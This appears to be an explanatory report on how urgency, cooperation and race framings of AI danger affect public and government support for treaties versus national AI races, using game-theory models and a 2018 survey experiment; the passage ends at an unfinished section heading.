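# Urgency and international cooperation as messages about AI danger

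## What the two messages say and how their effects are measured

People who warn the public about artificial intelligence (AI) are often thinking of superintelligence, which is AI that far surpasses the best human minds in virtually every field. Some stress that the danger is grave and near, others that countries share the danger and have to manage it together. Still others fear most that a rival country will get the technology first. The choice of emphasis may affect which policies people support, because the same alarming facts can be used to argue for a treaty or for trying to build superintelligence before other countries do.

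Here is one invented warning, written three ways for American readers:

- As an urgency message: "Companies are building AI that nobody knows how to control. It could kill us all, and it could be here in two years. Government must act now, because after that it will be too late."
- As a cooperation message: "Companies are building AI that nobody knows how to control. If it escapes, Americans and Chinese will be in the same trouble. The two governments should agree on a limit and let inspectors check that both keep to it."
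- As a race message: "Companies are building AI of enormous power, and China's are building it too. If China gets there first, it will set the terms for everyone else. America has to win."

In an urgency message, the speaker says that the danger from AI is severe, close in time, or both, and that action cannot wait. In a cooperation message, the speaker says that countries share the danger and should limit it together, for instance by treaty or common safety rules. In a race message, the speaker says that the main danger is a rival country getting advanced AI first. A message's frame is the aspect of an issue that it emphasizes. All three messages start from the fact that companies are building powerful AI, but they frame it as a threat to life, a shared danger and a contest between nations, respectively.

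Scholars have argued for years about describing AI development as a race. In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018) examined the risks of both race rhetoric and an actual race, including an incentive to cut corners on safety, and looked for other framings that might foster collaboration. *Reimagining the AI Arms Race* (Harding, Turobov and colleagues, 2026) collects essays by diplomats, academics and others on the limits of the arms-race metaphor.

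### The parts of each message

Urgency can involve severity (how bad the outcome would be), imminence (how soon it could come) and a deadline (a time after which action is useless), in any combination. In May 2023, hundreds of AI scientists and the heads of several leading AI companies signed a statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The statement is almost entirely about severity and gives no date. Katja Grace, who surveys AI researchers, quoted it in TIME that year. In November 2026, Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, emphasized imminence when he wrote that "superintelligence is arriving" and that people's conduct over the next year would matter greatly. Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* paired his post with a deadline from the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, who gave Congress "maybe a year" to act. A deadline can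 also lack a date, as in the title of Miotti's (2026) call for a ban, *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*.

Imminence and deadlines are different, since a danger fifteen years away could still have a deadline next year if the last practical chance to prevent it is about to pass. Listeners may also draw different conclusions from them. Hearing "soon" or "one year left" gives people a reason to hurry, but "one year left" also gives anyone who thinks governments need a decade to negotiate a treaty a reason to give up on one.

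The cooperation message combines a diagnosis (the danger is shared), a remedy (an agreement) and an assurance (others will do their part). Protesters from the movement Stop The AI Race expressed most of this message outside OpenAI's San Francisco headquarters in November 2026. According to HeadTopics' *Manifestations Stop The AI Race*, they described superintelligence as a threat to humanity and demanded a binding treaty between Washington and Beijing, modeled on the 1968 nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Zack M. Davis, a former software engineer, said that if Anthropic or the United States halted alone, OpenAI or China would pull ahead.

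His point explains why the assurance should be treated separately. A person may accept that the danger is shared and like the idea of a treaty but oppose signing one because the other side would cheat. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), a strategic analysis by Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman, also stresses this problem. It argues that states that would prefer mutual restraint will still race if they expect others to, and it calls for ways to verify compliance. Real appeals often give skeptics little assurance that the other side will comply. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November 2026 that Presidents Trump and Xi had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions made with AI, but VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks contained the agreement.

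A speech can praise international cooperation without being a cooperation message in this sense. In July 2026 Xi called for a "symphony of international cooperation" on AI. The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026) reports that he urged countries to use open-source AI and offered to help developing nations build their own capabilities. The speech was about access to AI, and a listener could agree with all of it without wanting any limit on superintelligence.

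Race messages vary as well. At the same November summit where he claimed world leadership in superintelligence, Trump called the technology "almost completely good," which leaves little room for alarm about AI itself. Alex Karp, the head of the software company Palantir, instead calls AI dangerous and concludes that "either we win or China will win" (OODA Loop, *Palantir CEO Karp says AI is dangerous*). In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) define and reject the policy that usually goes with such messages. It holds that major powers serve their own interest by speeding up their most advanced AI work to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches capable humans at most mental tasks, before competitors do.

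### The same urgency, opposite requests

Karp's two sentences show that urgency and cooperation are separate issues, not opposites. Urgency concerns how large a danger is and how soon it could arrive. Cooperation and racing are responses to the danger, and people cite its urgency to argue for either one.

The protesters in San Francisco combined urgency with a call for a treaty. So did Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, when he responded to speeches by world leaders at the United Nations. His *Statement* (2026) joins the two messages in the phrase "the urgency of our shared situation." Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, combined urgency with a call for national leadership. *The Free World Must Prevail*, part of his 2024 manuscript *Situational Awareness*, argues that in the race to AGI "the free world's very survival will be at stake." Lawfare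 reports that he expected AGI as soon as 2027. The stakes he described were as severe and imminent as those the protesters described. Also in 2024, a congressional commission on China recommended a program modeled on the Manhattan Project to get to AGI first. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) collects this and several other race messages.

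*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) sorts expert statements into doctrines and traces the split between the two camps to one belief about whether the first builder of superintelligence can control it. Adherents of the "dominance doctrine" expect that builder to gain overwhelming power over everyone else. Adherents of the "extinction doctrine" largely agree with them about how fast and how far AI will advance, but think the builder will lose control of it. Miotti, a co-author, campaigns for a ban, so the taxonomy comes from a party to the dispute, though it rests on quotations from both sides.

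If the split does lie there, an audience told only that superintelligence is near and immensely powerful has heard only what both camps agree on. The case against sprinting also needs the claim that winning would not help. Grace made that claim in TIME by comparing the situation to a crowd on thin ice with riches on the far shore, where one person decides to sprint because he trusts his own footing more than another person's. In *AI as a Trojan horse race* (2026), she grants that companies and countries are going fast but denies that speed is clearly good for them, even from a selfish standpoint.

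Many speakers also mix the messages. Amadori and colleagues quote Aschenbrenner's plan to race first and cooperate later, offering China a deal on safety and nonproliferation once the United States is clearly going to win. In Mint's *US-China AI Dialogue*, Bessent presents cooperation on AI risks as necessary, with strategic competition continuing alongside it.

### The suspected trade-off

The suspicion is that urgency may raise demand for action but shift it toward fast national measures, while cooperation may point to the right remedy but motivate fewer people or seem too slow. National measures could mean domestic safety regulation or a national program to build AI faster, and the second could undo what the person giving the warning wanted.

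Congresswoman Yassamin Ansari replied to Wang's post that action "can't wait until 2027" and asked Congress to rein in the AI companies, pause advanced development and ban superintelligence. A legislature can attempt all of that by itself, and her reply, as Common Dreams quotes it, doesn't ask for talks with China. In *The AI Arms Race Isn't Inevitable*, Werner (2024) opposes framing AI as a competition with China, but calls that framing essentially the only effective way at present to win support from both American parties for government spending. This is her reading of Washington politics, not the result of a test.

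The opposite prediction is just as easy to defend. Someone convinced that superintelligence would kill people no matter who built it has little reason to want their country to build it first, and may come to see a treaty as the only worthwhile measure. Werner herself thinks collaboration is more plausible once the danger to the world order is clear. By this reasoning, stressing severity could increase support for a treaty, while stressing imminence and deadlines could reduce support for anything that takes years to negotiate. This is a guess about psychology, and the size of each effect has to be measured.

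### Four outcomes that surveys can confuse

"The message worked" can mean at least four things: people worry more about AI, they support domestic regulation, they support an international agreement, or they act, for example by signing a petition or calling a representative. Only the second and third are policy support, which means stated agreement with a particular measure. Respondents can state their agreement without giving anything up.

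People who worry about AI don't necessarily support regulating it. *Understanding support for AI regulation* (2025), a statistical analysis of how survey answers depend on one another, found that support for legal requirements depended largely on whether people thought existing EU policy was adequate. Someone who is frightened of AI but thinks the current rules are sufficient may see no reason to ask for more.

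Support for regulating AI also doesn't necessarily mean support for an international agreement. For *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) surveyed 14,239 people in seven countries in December 2025. Agreement that AI requires regulation was strong in all seven and highest in China, the United Kingdom and the United States. Respondents also chose between pairs of hypothetical regulatory proposals that varied in three features, including whether the rules were national or international. Respondents in five countries favored international rules, but in the two countries whose agreement matters most, Chinese respondents preferred national rules and Americans showed no clear preference.

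The survey's breakdown by attitude offers a possible reason. People who saw AI as riskier prioritized safety over innovation more strongly. People who already favored solving global problems together, even if that meant giving up some national sovereignty, had a stronger preference for international rules. A message that only raises perceived risk might therefore strengthen the preference for safety without affecting the preference for international rules. The survey cannot confirm this, because it compares people who already differed and respondents were not shown a warning.

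### Random assignment, control groups and treatment effects

To find out what a message does, researchers need to know what the same kind of people would have answered without it. Suppose they recruit 3,000 Americans and let a computer place each one by chance in one of three groups of 1,000. One group reads an urgency message and another a cooperation message. The remaining thousand, the control group, read nothing about AI. Because chance alone decides who reads what (this is random assignment), the groups should be alike on average in age, party and earlier opinions. Everyone then answers the same questions. The treatment effect of a message is the average difference between those who read it and the control group, or between the readers of two messages where the study compares them directly. With invented results:

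| Outcome | Control group | Urgency message | Cooperation message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worries about AI | 50% | 62% | 53% |
| Supports domestic safety rules | 60% | 68% | 61% |
| Supports a treaty with China | 40% | 38% | 47% |
| Signs a petition | 3% | 5% | 3% |

The urgency message has a treatment effect of 12 percentage points on worry (62 minus 50) and minus 2 points on the treaty (38 minus 40). A researcher who asked only about worry would conclude that the urgency message is more effective, but the cooperation message has a larger effect on the treaty, at 7 points.

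With a thousand people in each group, the margin of error on the treaty differences is a little over 4 points either way. The 7-point gain exceeds that margin, but the 2-point loss could easily be chance, so these figures would not prove that urgency reduces support for a treaty. To detect the other half of the suspected trade-off, a shift toward racing, the survey would also need to ask something like whether the government should pay to build AI faster.

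Without the control group, the cooperation message would still beat the urgency message by 9 points on the treaty, but nobody could tell whether cooperation had raised support or urgency had lowered it. Many tests by campaigns and pollsters have no control group, so they can rank messages against each other but cannot show that any of them works better than no message.

Randomized experiments on AI warnings are the most direct evidence, but few exist. There are more experiments on health, climate and nuclear weapons, and they can show how people respond to fear, deadlines and appeals to common effort, though the public starts with different beliefs about those subjects than about AI. Polls measure how many people hold a view at a given moment, but not how a message would change that number. Game theory can show when a government that takes the danger seriously has reason to hold back and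 when it has reason to race. The record of real letters, speeches and protests shows what governments did afterwards, but there is no control group to show what they would have done anyway.

A rival's reaction can also appear in that record. Werner points out that China's leaders hear the race messages meant for Washington and may speed up in response, which Americans then treat as a reason to speed up too. A survey of American voters could show that a message raised support for safety rules by 8 points without detecting any of this reaction.

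## Theory: when urgency helps or hinders cooperation between rivals

Game theory is the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. Messages work by changing beliefs, so a game that shows which beliefs favor restraint also suggests which messages could help.

### A race with a shared catastrophe

Suppose two states each decide, once and without seeing the other's choice, whether to race to superintelligence or hold back. The first version of this game leaves out catastrophe. If both hold back, each gets a payoff of 3. If only one races, it gets 5 and its rival gets 0. If both race, they spend heavily for little advantage and get 1 each. These numbers are invented, and their order matters more than their size.

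Racing is then better whatever the rival does, since a state gets 5 instead of 3 if the rival holds back, and 1 instead of 0 if the rival races. Both states therefore race and get 1, though both would have preferred 3. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use one to explain the view of people who favor racing, which they then dispute.

The model can also include a catastrophe that leaves both states at −10, whoever caused it. Its probability is p if one state races and q if both do. A lone racer facing a 5% chance of catastrophe gets 5 with probability 0.95 and −10 with probability 0.05, so its average, or expected, payoff is 4.25. The table gives the expected payoff for one of the two states.

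| Chance of catastrophe | Both restrain | It races alone | It restrains, rival races | Both race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 5 | 0 | 1 |
| p = 5%, q = 5% | 3 | 4.25 | −0.5 | 0.45 |
| p = 20%, q = 20% | 3 | 2 | −2 | −1.2 |
| p = 20%, q = 30% | 3 | 2 | −2 | −2.3 |

At 5%, racing is still better whatever the rival does. At 20%, the game becomes an assurance game, in which a state does better to restrain if its rival restrains (3 against 2) and to race if its rival races (−1.2 against −2). In the last row, restraint is better whatever the rival does. With p at 20%, that holds whenever q is above 3/11, or about 27%.

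A speaker can change the game by changing what leaders believe about these numbers. Convincing both governments that the chance of catastrophe is 20% instead of 5% turns the prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game. Convincing them that catastrophe would be much worse has the same effect. Even at 5%, racing against a restrained rival is worse than restraint once the catastrophe is worse than −35. Stressing the winner's prize has the opposite effect. If leaders in the 20% game come to value winning alone at 7 instead of 5, a lone racer expects 3.6, and racing is again better whatever the rival does.

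In the assurance game, each government still needs some confidence that the other will show restraint, though well short of certainty. With both probabilities at 20%, restraint has the higher expected payoff if leaders put the chance that the rival will restrain above 4/9, or about 44%. If the payoff from catastrophe were −20 instead of −10, leaders would need less trust in the rival, and a chance of about 21% would be enough.

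It cannot replace all of it when one racer is as dangerous as two, because a state that stays out while its rival races runs the same risk as if it had joined and gives up its share of the prize. If the catastrophe leaves both states at −D, joining a racing rival is the better choice whenever 1 − q is greater than (q − p) × D. When q equals p, the right-hand side is zero, so the size of the catastrophe no longer matters.

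*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) treats this as the difference between a race to AGI and a nuclear standoff. In a standoff, a government that waits survives, so the worse a nuclear war would be, the bigger the prize must be for striking first to make sense. Suppose a first strike has a one-in-ten chance of disarming the enemy, with a loss of 1 from striking at all and a further loss of 100 if the strike fails. Under the paper's formula, the prize must then be 910. Doubling the loss from a failed strike raises it to 1,810. In the paper's AGI race, however, a government can't change the chance of catastrophe by waiting, so a worse catastrophe does not deter anyone from racing.

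That conclusion fails if a second racer adds to the danger, and there is reason to think one would. UChicago Harris (2026) describes a model by Ethan Bueno de Mesquita, Wioletta Dziuda and Mattias Polborn in which each additional firm leads the others to spend a larger share of their resources on speed and a smaller share on safety. In the same model, firms keep racing even when they expect to lose by it, because a catastrophe would hit them whether or not they took part. The same is true in the 20% game, where two racing states expect −1.2 each and neither gains by stopping alone.

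Other theorists have found similar regions. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) describes one case where two states pause out of self-interest, a "trust game" where they prefer a joint pause but fear being the only one to keep it, and a case of preemption where fear of the rival outweighs fear of catastrophe. In a fourth case, the front-runner pauses because it is likely to win and fears what winning would bring. The paper uses a 15% risk of catastrophe, taken from surveys of experts, and notes that such estimates are uncertain. In the invented game above, with p and q equal, the prisoner's dilemma becomes an assurance game at about 13%, which is too close to 15% for opinion surveys to establish which side of the threshold the world is on.

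Katja Grace's argument in TIME that AI differs from a classic arms race is largely about these numbers. In a classic arms race, one party could at least in theory get ahead and win. With AI, she argues, the winner may be the AI itself, so rushing can mean losing. She lists other factors that would change which choice is best: how much safety a slower pace adds, how far one party's precautions protect everyone, whether coming second is a small loss or a disaster, how much the danger rises when more parties speed up, and how others respond. She doesn't estimate these factors or prove that restraint is the best choice, but she shows that calling the situation an arms race assumes that racing is.

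### What "soon" does to a bargain

Governments that watch each other for years can respond to cheating, which they can't do in a game played once. Using the earlier payoffs without catastrophe, suppose the two states choose again every year. Each restrains itself until the other races, then races forever. If a state values a payoff next year at w times the same payoff this year, restraint forever is worth 3/(1 − w). Cheating brings 5 this year and 1 in every later year, which is worth 5 + w/(1 − w). Restraint is at least as good as cheating when w is at least (5 − 3)/(5 − 1), or 0.5.

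The weight depends on both patience and the chance of another round. If leaders value next year's payoff at 95% of this year's and see a 10% chance that the contest will end before then, the weight is 0.95 × 0.9, or 0.855, and the bargain holds easily. If they come to believe there is an even chance each year that somebody will win for good, the weight drops to 0.475 and the bargain fails, even though neither side has become greedier or more hostile.

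This is the main theoretical reason to worry about messages of the "two years left" kind, but their effect depends heavily on what the audience thinks is coming soon. Expecting somebody to win soon makes future retaliation less frightening, whereas believing that racing could soon kill everyone makes cheating less attractive today. With a 5% chance of catastrophe in any year when someone races, a cheater expects 4.25 in the first year and 0.45 a year afterwards, and the weight on the future needed for restraint falls from 0.5 to about 0.33. This calculation understates the harm of a catastrophe by counting it as one bad year. At 20%, cheating doesn't pay even in the first year. A message that time is short therefore threatens a bargain most among leaders who think the race can be won.

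*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) replaces the yearly choice with a continuous one, in which two firms set their development speed anywhere from a full pause to a maximum. If the firms respond only to their current positions and the hazard is low, racing is an equilibrium (neither firm gains by changing course alone), and two firms that are level cannot sustain a slower pace permanently. At intermediate hazards, both racing and keeping to a safer pace are equilibria. The threat of racing later can also give firms a reason to go slowly now, but only if they expect the contest to last long enough for the later racing to hurt them.

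### How race talk changes the race

Messages can also affect how much each side minds losing, which *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) calls enmity. In the paper's model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and a maximum, μ, and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its AI succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. Success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. A rival's success is worth 1 − e, where e is enmity, so when e is 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

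If no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, a team that cuts its safety, s, by a small amount, x, raises its chance of winning by x/μ. Winning rather than letting a rival win is worth s × e, so the expected gain is s × e × x/μ. The cut also adds risk in the cases where the team would have won anyway. With n teams, that is an expected loss of x/n. The gain and loss balance when s equals μ/(e × n), but s cannot go above 1. With two teams, an enmity of 1 and μ at 1, safety is 0.5 and the chance of disaster is 50%. With five teams, the chance of disaster is 80%. With two teams and half the enmity, it is zero.

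A race message that describes a rival's victory as the end of freedom directly raises enmity (e), and a cooperation message may lower it. Armstrong and colleagues left out enmities above 1, at which a team would choose disaster over a rival's success, but real people have held that view. Rendall and colleagues quote a warning by the AI researcher Dan Hendrycks and two co-authors that officials in an AI race might follow the logic of the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" and accept a double-digit risk of losing control.

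More surprisingly, the race in the model becomes more dangerous when teams know more about their capabilities. In the example with two teams and an enmity of 1, the chance of disaster rises from 50% to 67% if each team learns its own capability, and is also 67% if both capabilities are public. When capabilities are public, the leader's safety equals its lead divided by enmity, so the closer the race, the greater the danger. News that China is only months behind would therefore tend to reduce American caution, even if it were true.

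An experiment with human players had a broadly similar result. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) found that falling behind led players to take unsafe actions. The players competed in pairs. Unsafe actions brought a larger immediate reward and moved a player ahead faster, but raised that player's own chance of a setback after winning or tying the race. The setback affected only that player, so the experiment doesn't show how people behave when a reckless winner would harm everyone. It also didn't test governments, which have advisers and rivals of their own.

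In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, teams have no treaty and can use what they learn about each other's capabilities only to compete. The danger of revealing capabilities in the model therefore may not apply to inspections under a treaty. The three researchers recommend building trust, sharing technology and merging projects, and they suggest that teams could then agree to take more care than the race would otherwise allow. They also note that secrecy can reduce the danger in a hostile race but makes such agreements harder to reach.

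Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh warn that an AI race, or talk of one, could weaken safety and raise the risk of conflict. They accept that the talk partly reflects real changes, such as companies' competition for scarce researchers and China's announced ambition to lead in AI.

The assurance game shows how such talk could start a race even if it were false at first. In the 20% game, two governments that each think the other is 60% likely to hold back will both hold back. If commentators in each capital persuade leaders that the other side is already racing, and each government's estimate drops to 30%, both will race, and each will conclude from the other's behavior that the commentators were right.

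A race message might also lead China's leaders to try to stop American development rather than race faster, if they believed that they could not catch up and that defeat would be permanent. Werner fears that China might try to disrupt the production of advanced chips or take military action against Taiwan. Rendall and colleagues see reasons to doubt that either power would start a preventive war, since both have nuclear weapons and leaders still tend to regard superintelligence as science fiction. The second reason would weaken as urgency messages persuaded leaders to take superintelligence seriously.

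### The case for racing

A careful advocate of racing can accept everything above about the danger, including that superintelligence might kill everyone, and still argue that a country that stops alone leaves the last and most dangerous steps to someone else. On this view, a treaty would be better, but no government can be sure that a foreign laboratory has stopped, and a country that cheated could gain a decisive advantage. If the rival also takes fewer precautions, the world is safest when a careful country is far enough ahead to slow down at the critical moment.

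Aschenbrenner made the last step explicit in 2024. As Rendall and colleagues quote him, "a healthy lead gives us room to maneuver," because the leader can use part of that lead to work on alignment, which means getting AI to pursue the goals its makers intend. Politicians make the simpler claim that leadership is itself protection. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), which disputes that claim, cites Vice President Vance's statement in Paris that only American leadership can "safeguard American AI."

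The argument works if its premises are true. Suppose the reckless rival is certain to race and has a 40% chance of causing catastrophe if it races alone. The careful country's expected payoff is then −4 if it stays out. If joining lowered the chance of catastrophe to 25%, because the careful country would often win and would act more safely, its expected payoff would be −1.75. Joining is better as long as the chance of catastrophe with both countries racing is below 5/11, or about 45%. The dispute is therefore about whether a second, more careful racer makes the world safer or drives both countries to take more risks.

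The premise that the rival will race regardless is uncertain. Rendall and colleagues argue that China, "at any rate in public," isn't obviously talking or behaving as if it were trying to beat the United States to superintelligence. Neither country has secrecy and technology controls like those of the nuclear arms race, and Washington has allowed Nvidia to ship its H200 AI chips to China under certain conditions. This is good evidence against an open race, though it does less to rule out a hidden program.

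Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that racing makes rivals more likely to race, so a country or firm that races because it assumes its rival will could also make that assumption come true. The model by Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors implies the reverse as well, that a firm that credibly commits to slower, safer development should lead its competitors to slow down. A government would probably find such a commitment harder to make than a firm would, because courts and contracts can bind a firm.

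The advocate's strongest argument concerns verification. Rendall and colleagues consider it an open question whether anyone could verify a limit and whether states would accept the necessary monitoring. In the long run, better algorithms may let people build superintelligence on widely available hardware. The experts in Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) collectively consider traditional arms control ill-suited to AGI and propose new forms of governance, such as an "AI cartel" to separate military from civilian uses.

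A promise can still be useful without perfect inspection. Suppose that in the 5% game inspectors sometimes catch a secret racer early enough for the other state to start racing too. The cheat then expects 0.45 if caught and 4.25 if not, so cheating is the worse choice if the chance of being caught in time is above about one in three. If a secret program needs six months to win and inspectors need a year to find it, the chance of catching it in time is zero. So faster AI progress makes a treaty harder to enforce, as well as harder to negotiate in time.

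Some developers would surely be less careful than others. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2020 study that found 72 AGI research programs in 37 countries, with several of the programs run by people who dismissed safety concerns. When any developer can go ahead alone, the least cautious may decide the outcome for everyone.

However, it is harder to explain why a rational rival would race recklessly. At a 40% chance of catastrophe, the rival in the example would expect −1 from racing alone, compared with 3 from mutual restraint. It would insist on racing only if it valued victory far more than the game assumes or didn't believe the 40% estimate. If it doesn't believe the estimate, convincing it of the danger may do more good than outrunning it. A worried government can also make a rival's program safer without a treaty. Rendall and colleagues point out that no state gains when another loses control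 of its AI, and that the United States shared information with the Soviet Union about permissive action links, devices that hinder the unauthorized use of nuclear weapons.

The model of Armstrong and colleagues gives some support to Aschenbrenner's point about the value of a lead, because a leader far enough ahead in the model can take full safety precautions without losing the race. In practice, the lead must also survive the rival's reaction, and the leader must use it for safety. The rival might take greater risks, as players who had fallen behind did in the experiment, and Rendall and colleagues see little sign that the Trump administration cares whether superintelligence would be aligned. The case for racing is fairly strong against a rival that is already committed to racing and cannot be persuaded to stop, but much weaker for starting a race that the other side has not clearly joined.

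### What the models leave out

The models treat a state as a single person with one list of payoffs, but the people who decide how fast to go may have more to gain from winning than the public does. Grace observes that for most people it may not matter much if Meta beats Microsoft, while researchers and investors seeking fame and fortune might care a great deal. A country could be in an assurance game while its companies, which influence its policy, are in a prisoner's dilemma. For example, Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* quotes an essay opposing safety regulation in which the investor Marc Andreessen named Chinese dominance as AI's greatest risk. Companies can also benefit from restraint. Bueno de Mesquita notes that a firm may want rules for the whole industry because they reduce the pressure to sacrifice safety to keep up.

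The models also leave out how people feel about the way others try to restrain them. Baum (2017), in *On the promotion of safe and socially beneficial artificial intelligence*, divides efforts to influence AI developers into extrinsic measures, such as outside regulations and incentives, and intrinsic ones, which make developers want to build beneficial AI. He argues that developers' reactions can decide whether a rule succeeds. For example, laws requiring dog owners to clean up generally work with little enforcement, while some people think a ban on flag burning would lead to more of it, as a protest. He recommends that messages come from people developers respect and make beneficial AI appealing. Research on AI developers was scarce, so Baum drew on other fields such as environmental protection, and his advice concerns developers, not governments. Still, it suggests that a warning that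 portrays developers as villains could make them more opposed to the rules it is meant to support.

In the games above, both governments hold the same beliefs about the danger. For anyone giving a warning, the largest omission may be that one government might not believe it. If American leaders put the chance of catastrophe at 20%, whether one country races or both do, and Chinese leaders put it at 5%, China prefers to race whatever the United States does. American leaders who realize this expect −2 from restraint and −1.2 from racing, so they race too, despite their fear. The result is the same with the countries reversed, so in this game a warning that only one government believes does not prevent a race.

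Rendall and colleagues expect many policymakers to dismiss superintelligence for lack of concrete evidence and experience. That would weaken an urgency message, but people who doubt that superintelligence is possible have little reason to race for it. Leaders can instead accept only the part of a warning that both camps agree on, that superintelligence is near and powerful. In the game, that favors racing because it raises the prize but not the danger.

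## Randomized experiments on messages about AI danger

Only an experiment can show whether a warning gives people the beliefs that, according to game theory, would make restraint attractive. The closest test of the messages this report covers was run in June 2018, more than four years before ChatGPT came out. In *Artificial Intelligence*, Zhang and Dafoe (2019) gave 2,000 American adults different versions of a short article about competition with China and then asked what the United States should do.

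### One article, four endings

All the respondents read that analysts believed an AI arms race was beginning, with the United States and China investing billions of dollars in AI for weapons, surveillance and cyber operations. For the 510 people in the control group, the article stopped there. The others also read one of three endings:

- Stay ahead of China (505 people): Military and industry leaders want the government to spend much more on AI. A leaked memo by a National Security Council official likens China's program to the Manhattan Project.
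- War risk (493 people): The two countries may rush to deploy military AI that they can't fully understand or control, and an accident could escalate to nuclear weapons. Elon Musk calls competition for AI superiority the most likely cause of a third world war.
- Common humanity (492 people): The same paragraph about accidents appears, but the quotation comes from the physicist Stephen Hawking. He warns that AI could be the worst event in the history of civilization, and adds that researchers can create AI for the good of the world if they manage it properly.

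Respondents then rated two statements on a scale from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). One was that the United States should invest more in military AI to avoid falling behind China, "even if doing so may exacerbate the arms race." The other was that it should work hard to cooperate with China, for instance through common safety standards, even if that meant giving up some American advantages. The averages below are calculated from the published answers, with "don't know" counted as the overall average, as in Zhang and Dafoe's analysis.

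| Ending | Military investment: agree | Disagree | Average score | Cooperation: agree | Disagree | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (control) | 49% | 14% | 0.61 | 49% | 16% | 0.55 |
| Stay ahead of China | 48% | 17% | 0.54 | 46% | 19% | 0.46 |
| War risk | 46% | 20% | 0.45 | 50% | 16% | 0.61 |
| Common humanity | 50% | 13% | 0.60 | 51% | 15% | 0.60 |

Only the war-risk ending clearly changed an answer. It lowered the share of people who agreed with military investment by 3 percentage points and raised the share who disagreed by 6. Zhang and Dafoe write that it reduced agreement by 27%, but that figure appears to be the fall in the average score, from 0.61 to 0.45.

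A percentage change in this score means little because the scale's zero point is arbitrary. If Zhang and Dafoe had numbered the same answers from 1 to 5, the averages would have been 3.61 and 3.45, a fall of less than 5%. They describe the result better in their executive summary, where they write that the information "slightly decreases" support.

Even this slight effect could be due to chance. Before rounding, the drop is about 0.17 points, with a margin of error of about 0.14 either way if one ignores the survey's weighting. The study also made six comparisons (three endings on two statements), so even if no ending had any effect, there would be roughly a one-in-four chance that at least one comparison would pass the usual 5% test. None of the changes in support for cooperation was large enough to rule out chance.

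The war-risk ending was an urgency message about the severity of the danger, without a date, and its readers became less keen on military competition. One paragraph also blamed the danger on racing, which gave readers a reason to doubt that winning would make them safe. But the common-humanity ending contained the same paragraph and left support for military investment almost unchanged. If the war-risk effect is real, the quotation probably produced it.

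The "stay ahead" ending did not raise support for military investment either. This is only weak evidence that race messages don't work, because the control group had also read that an arms race was under way. The experiment therefore measured only the effect of adding further arguments to that story. Each statement also mentioned its policy's downsides, so every group read an argument against each policy just before answering.

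None of the endings was a full cooperation message either. Hawking's words describe a shared danger and call for proper management, but they don't propose an agreement or assure readers that China would keep one. In a separate question, respondents gave an average estimate of 48% for the chance that the two countries can cooperate on making AI safe and aligned with human values. A message that raised this estimate might have had more effect on support for cooperation than one about common humanity.

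### The message and the messenger

Each message came with its own messenger. Musk ran two technology companies and was a familiar, divisive figure, Hawking was a revered scientist who had died three months before the survey, and the race ending relied on an unnamed official. A reader who turned against military AI after the war-risk ending may have found the argument persuasive, trusted Musk, or found a world war more frightening than a vaguer disaster. Hawking's hopeful closing words could also have reduced the alarm. Comparing the groups can't separate these explanations, a problem researchers call confounding.

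The remedy is to vary the speaker and the words separately. Some readers would see the war-risk quotation attributed to Musk and others would see it attributed to Hawking, with the same done for the common-humanity quotation. If both speakers produced the same drop, it could be attributed to the words. An online experiment on AI's environmental effects varied the messenger in this way, using a scientist and a journalist. The choice of messenger made very little difference, but the content of the message did matter. This is mildly reassuring about Zhang and Dafoe's result, although far more readers have strong feelings about Musk than about an unknown journalist.

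### Supporting both armament and cooperation

The suspected trade-off between urgency and cooperation assumes that people who want fast national action want less cooperation. Zhang and Dafoe's two statements, one on military investment and the other on cooperation with China, allow a rough check. The report's chapter *AI policy and U.S.-China relations* gives the correlation between the answers as −0.05. A correlation of −1 would mean that support for one policy fell in perfect step as support for the other rose, and 0 would mean no linear relationship. Knowing how a respondent felt about military investment therefore revealed almost nothing about how that person felt about cooperation with China.

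Many Americans therefore didn't treat the two policies as alternatives. The chapter also reports that 29% of those who favored cooperation favored military investment, but this is hard to reconcile with its other figures. About 48% of all respondents supported military investment, and because the correlation was so close to zero, the share among supporters of cooperation should have been about the same.

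Anyone measuring a message's effects can't assume that support for a treaty moves in the opposite direction from support for military investment or national action. Among readers of the war-risk ending, the correlation between support for military investment and support for cooperation was somewhat more negative, at −0.12, and Zhang and Dafoe conclude that these readers were more likely to see the policies as mutually exclusive. The difference is small, but it suggests that people may notice a conflict between arming and cooperating only when somebody points it out. Zhang and Dafoe recommend testing opinion pieces or videos that explain how military investment could make cooperation less likely.

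A low correlation doesn't prove that there is no trade-off. Some people tend to agree with whatever statement they read, which pushes correlations upward and can hide a real opposition between two views. Respondents could also endorse both policies without choosing between them, while a government may have to choose between a weapons program and a treaty limiting it. The statement about investment was about military AI, and a person could want better drones without wanting to race to superintelligence.

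### Whether fear of extinction crowds out other concerns

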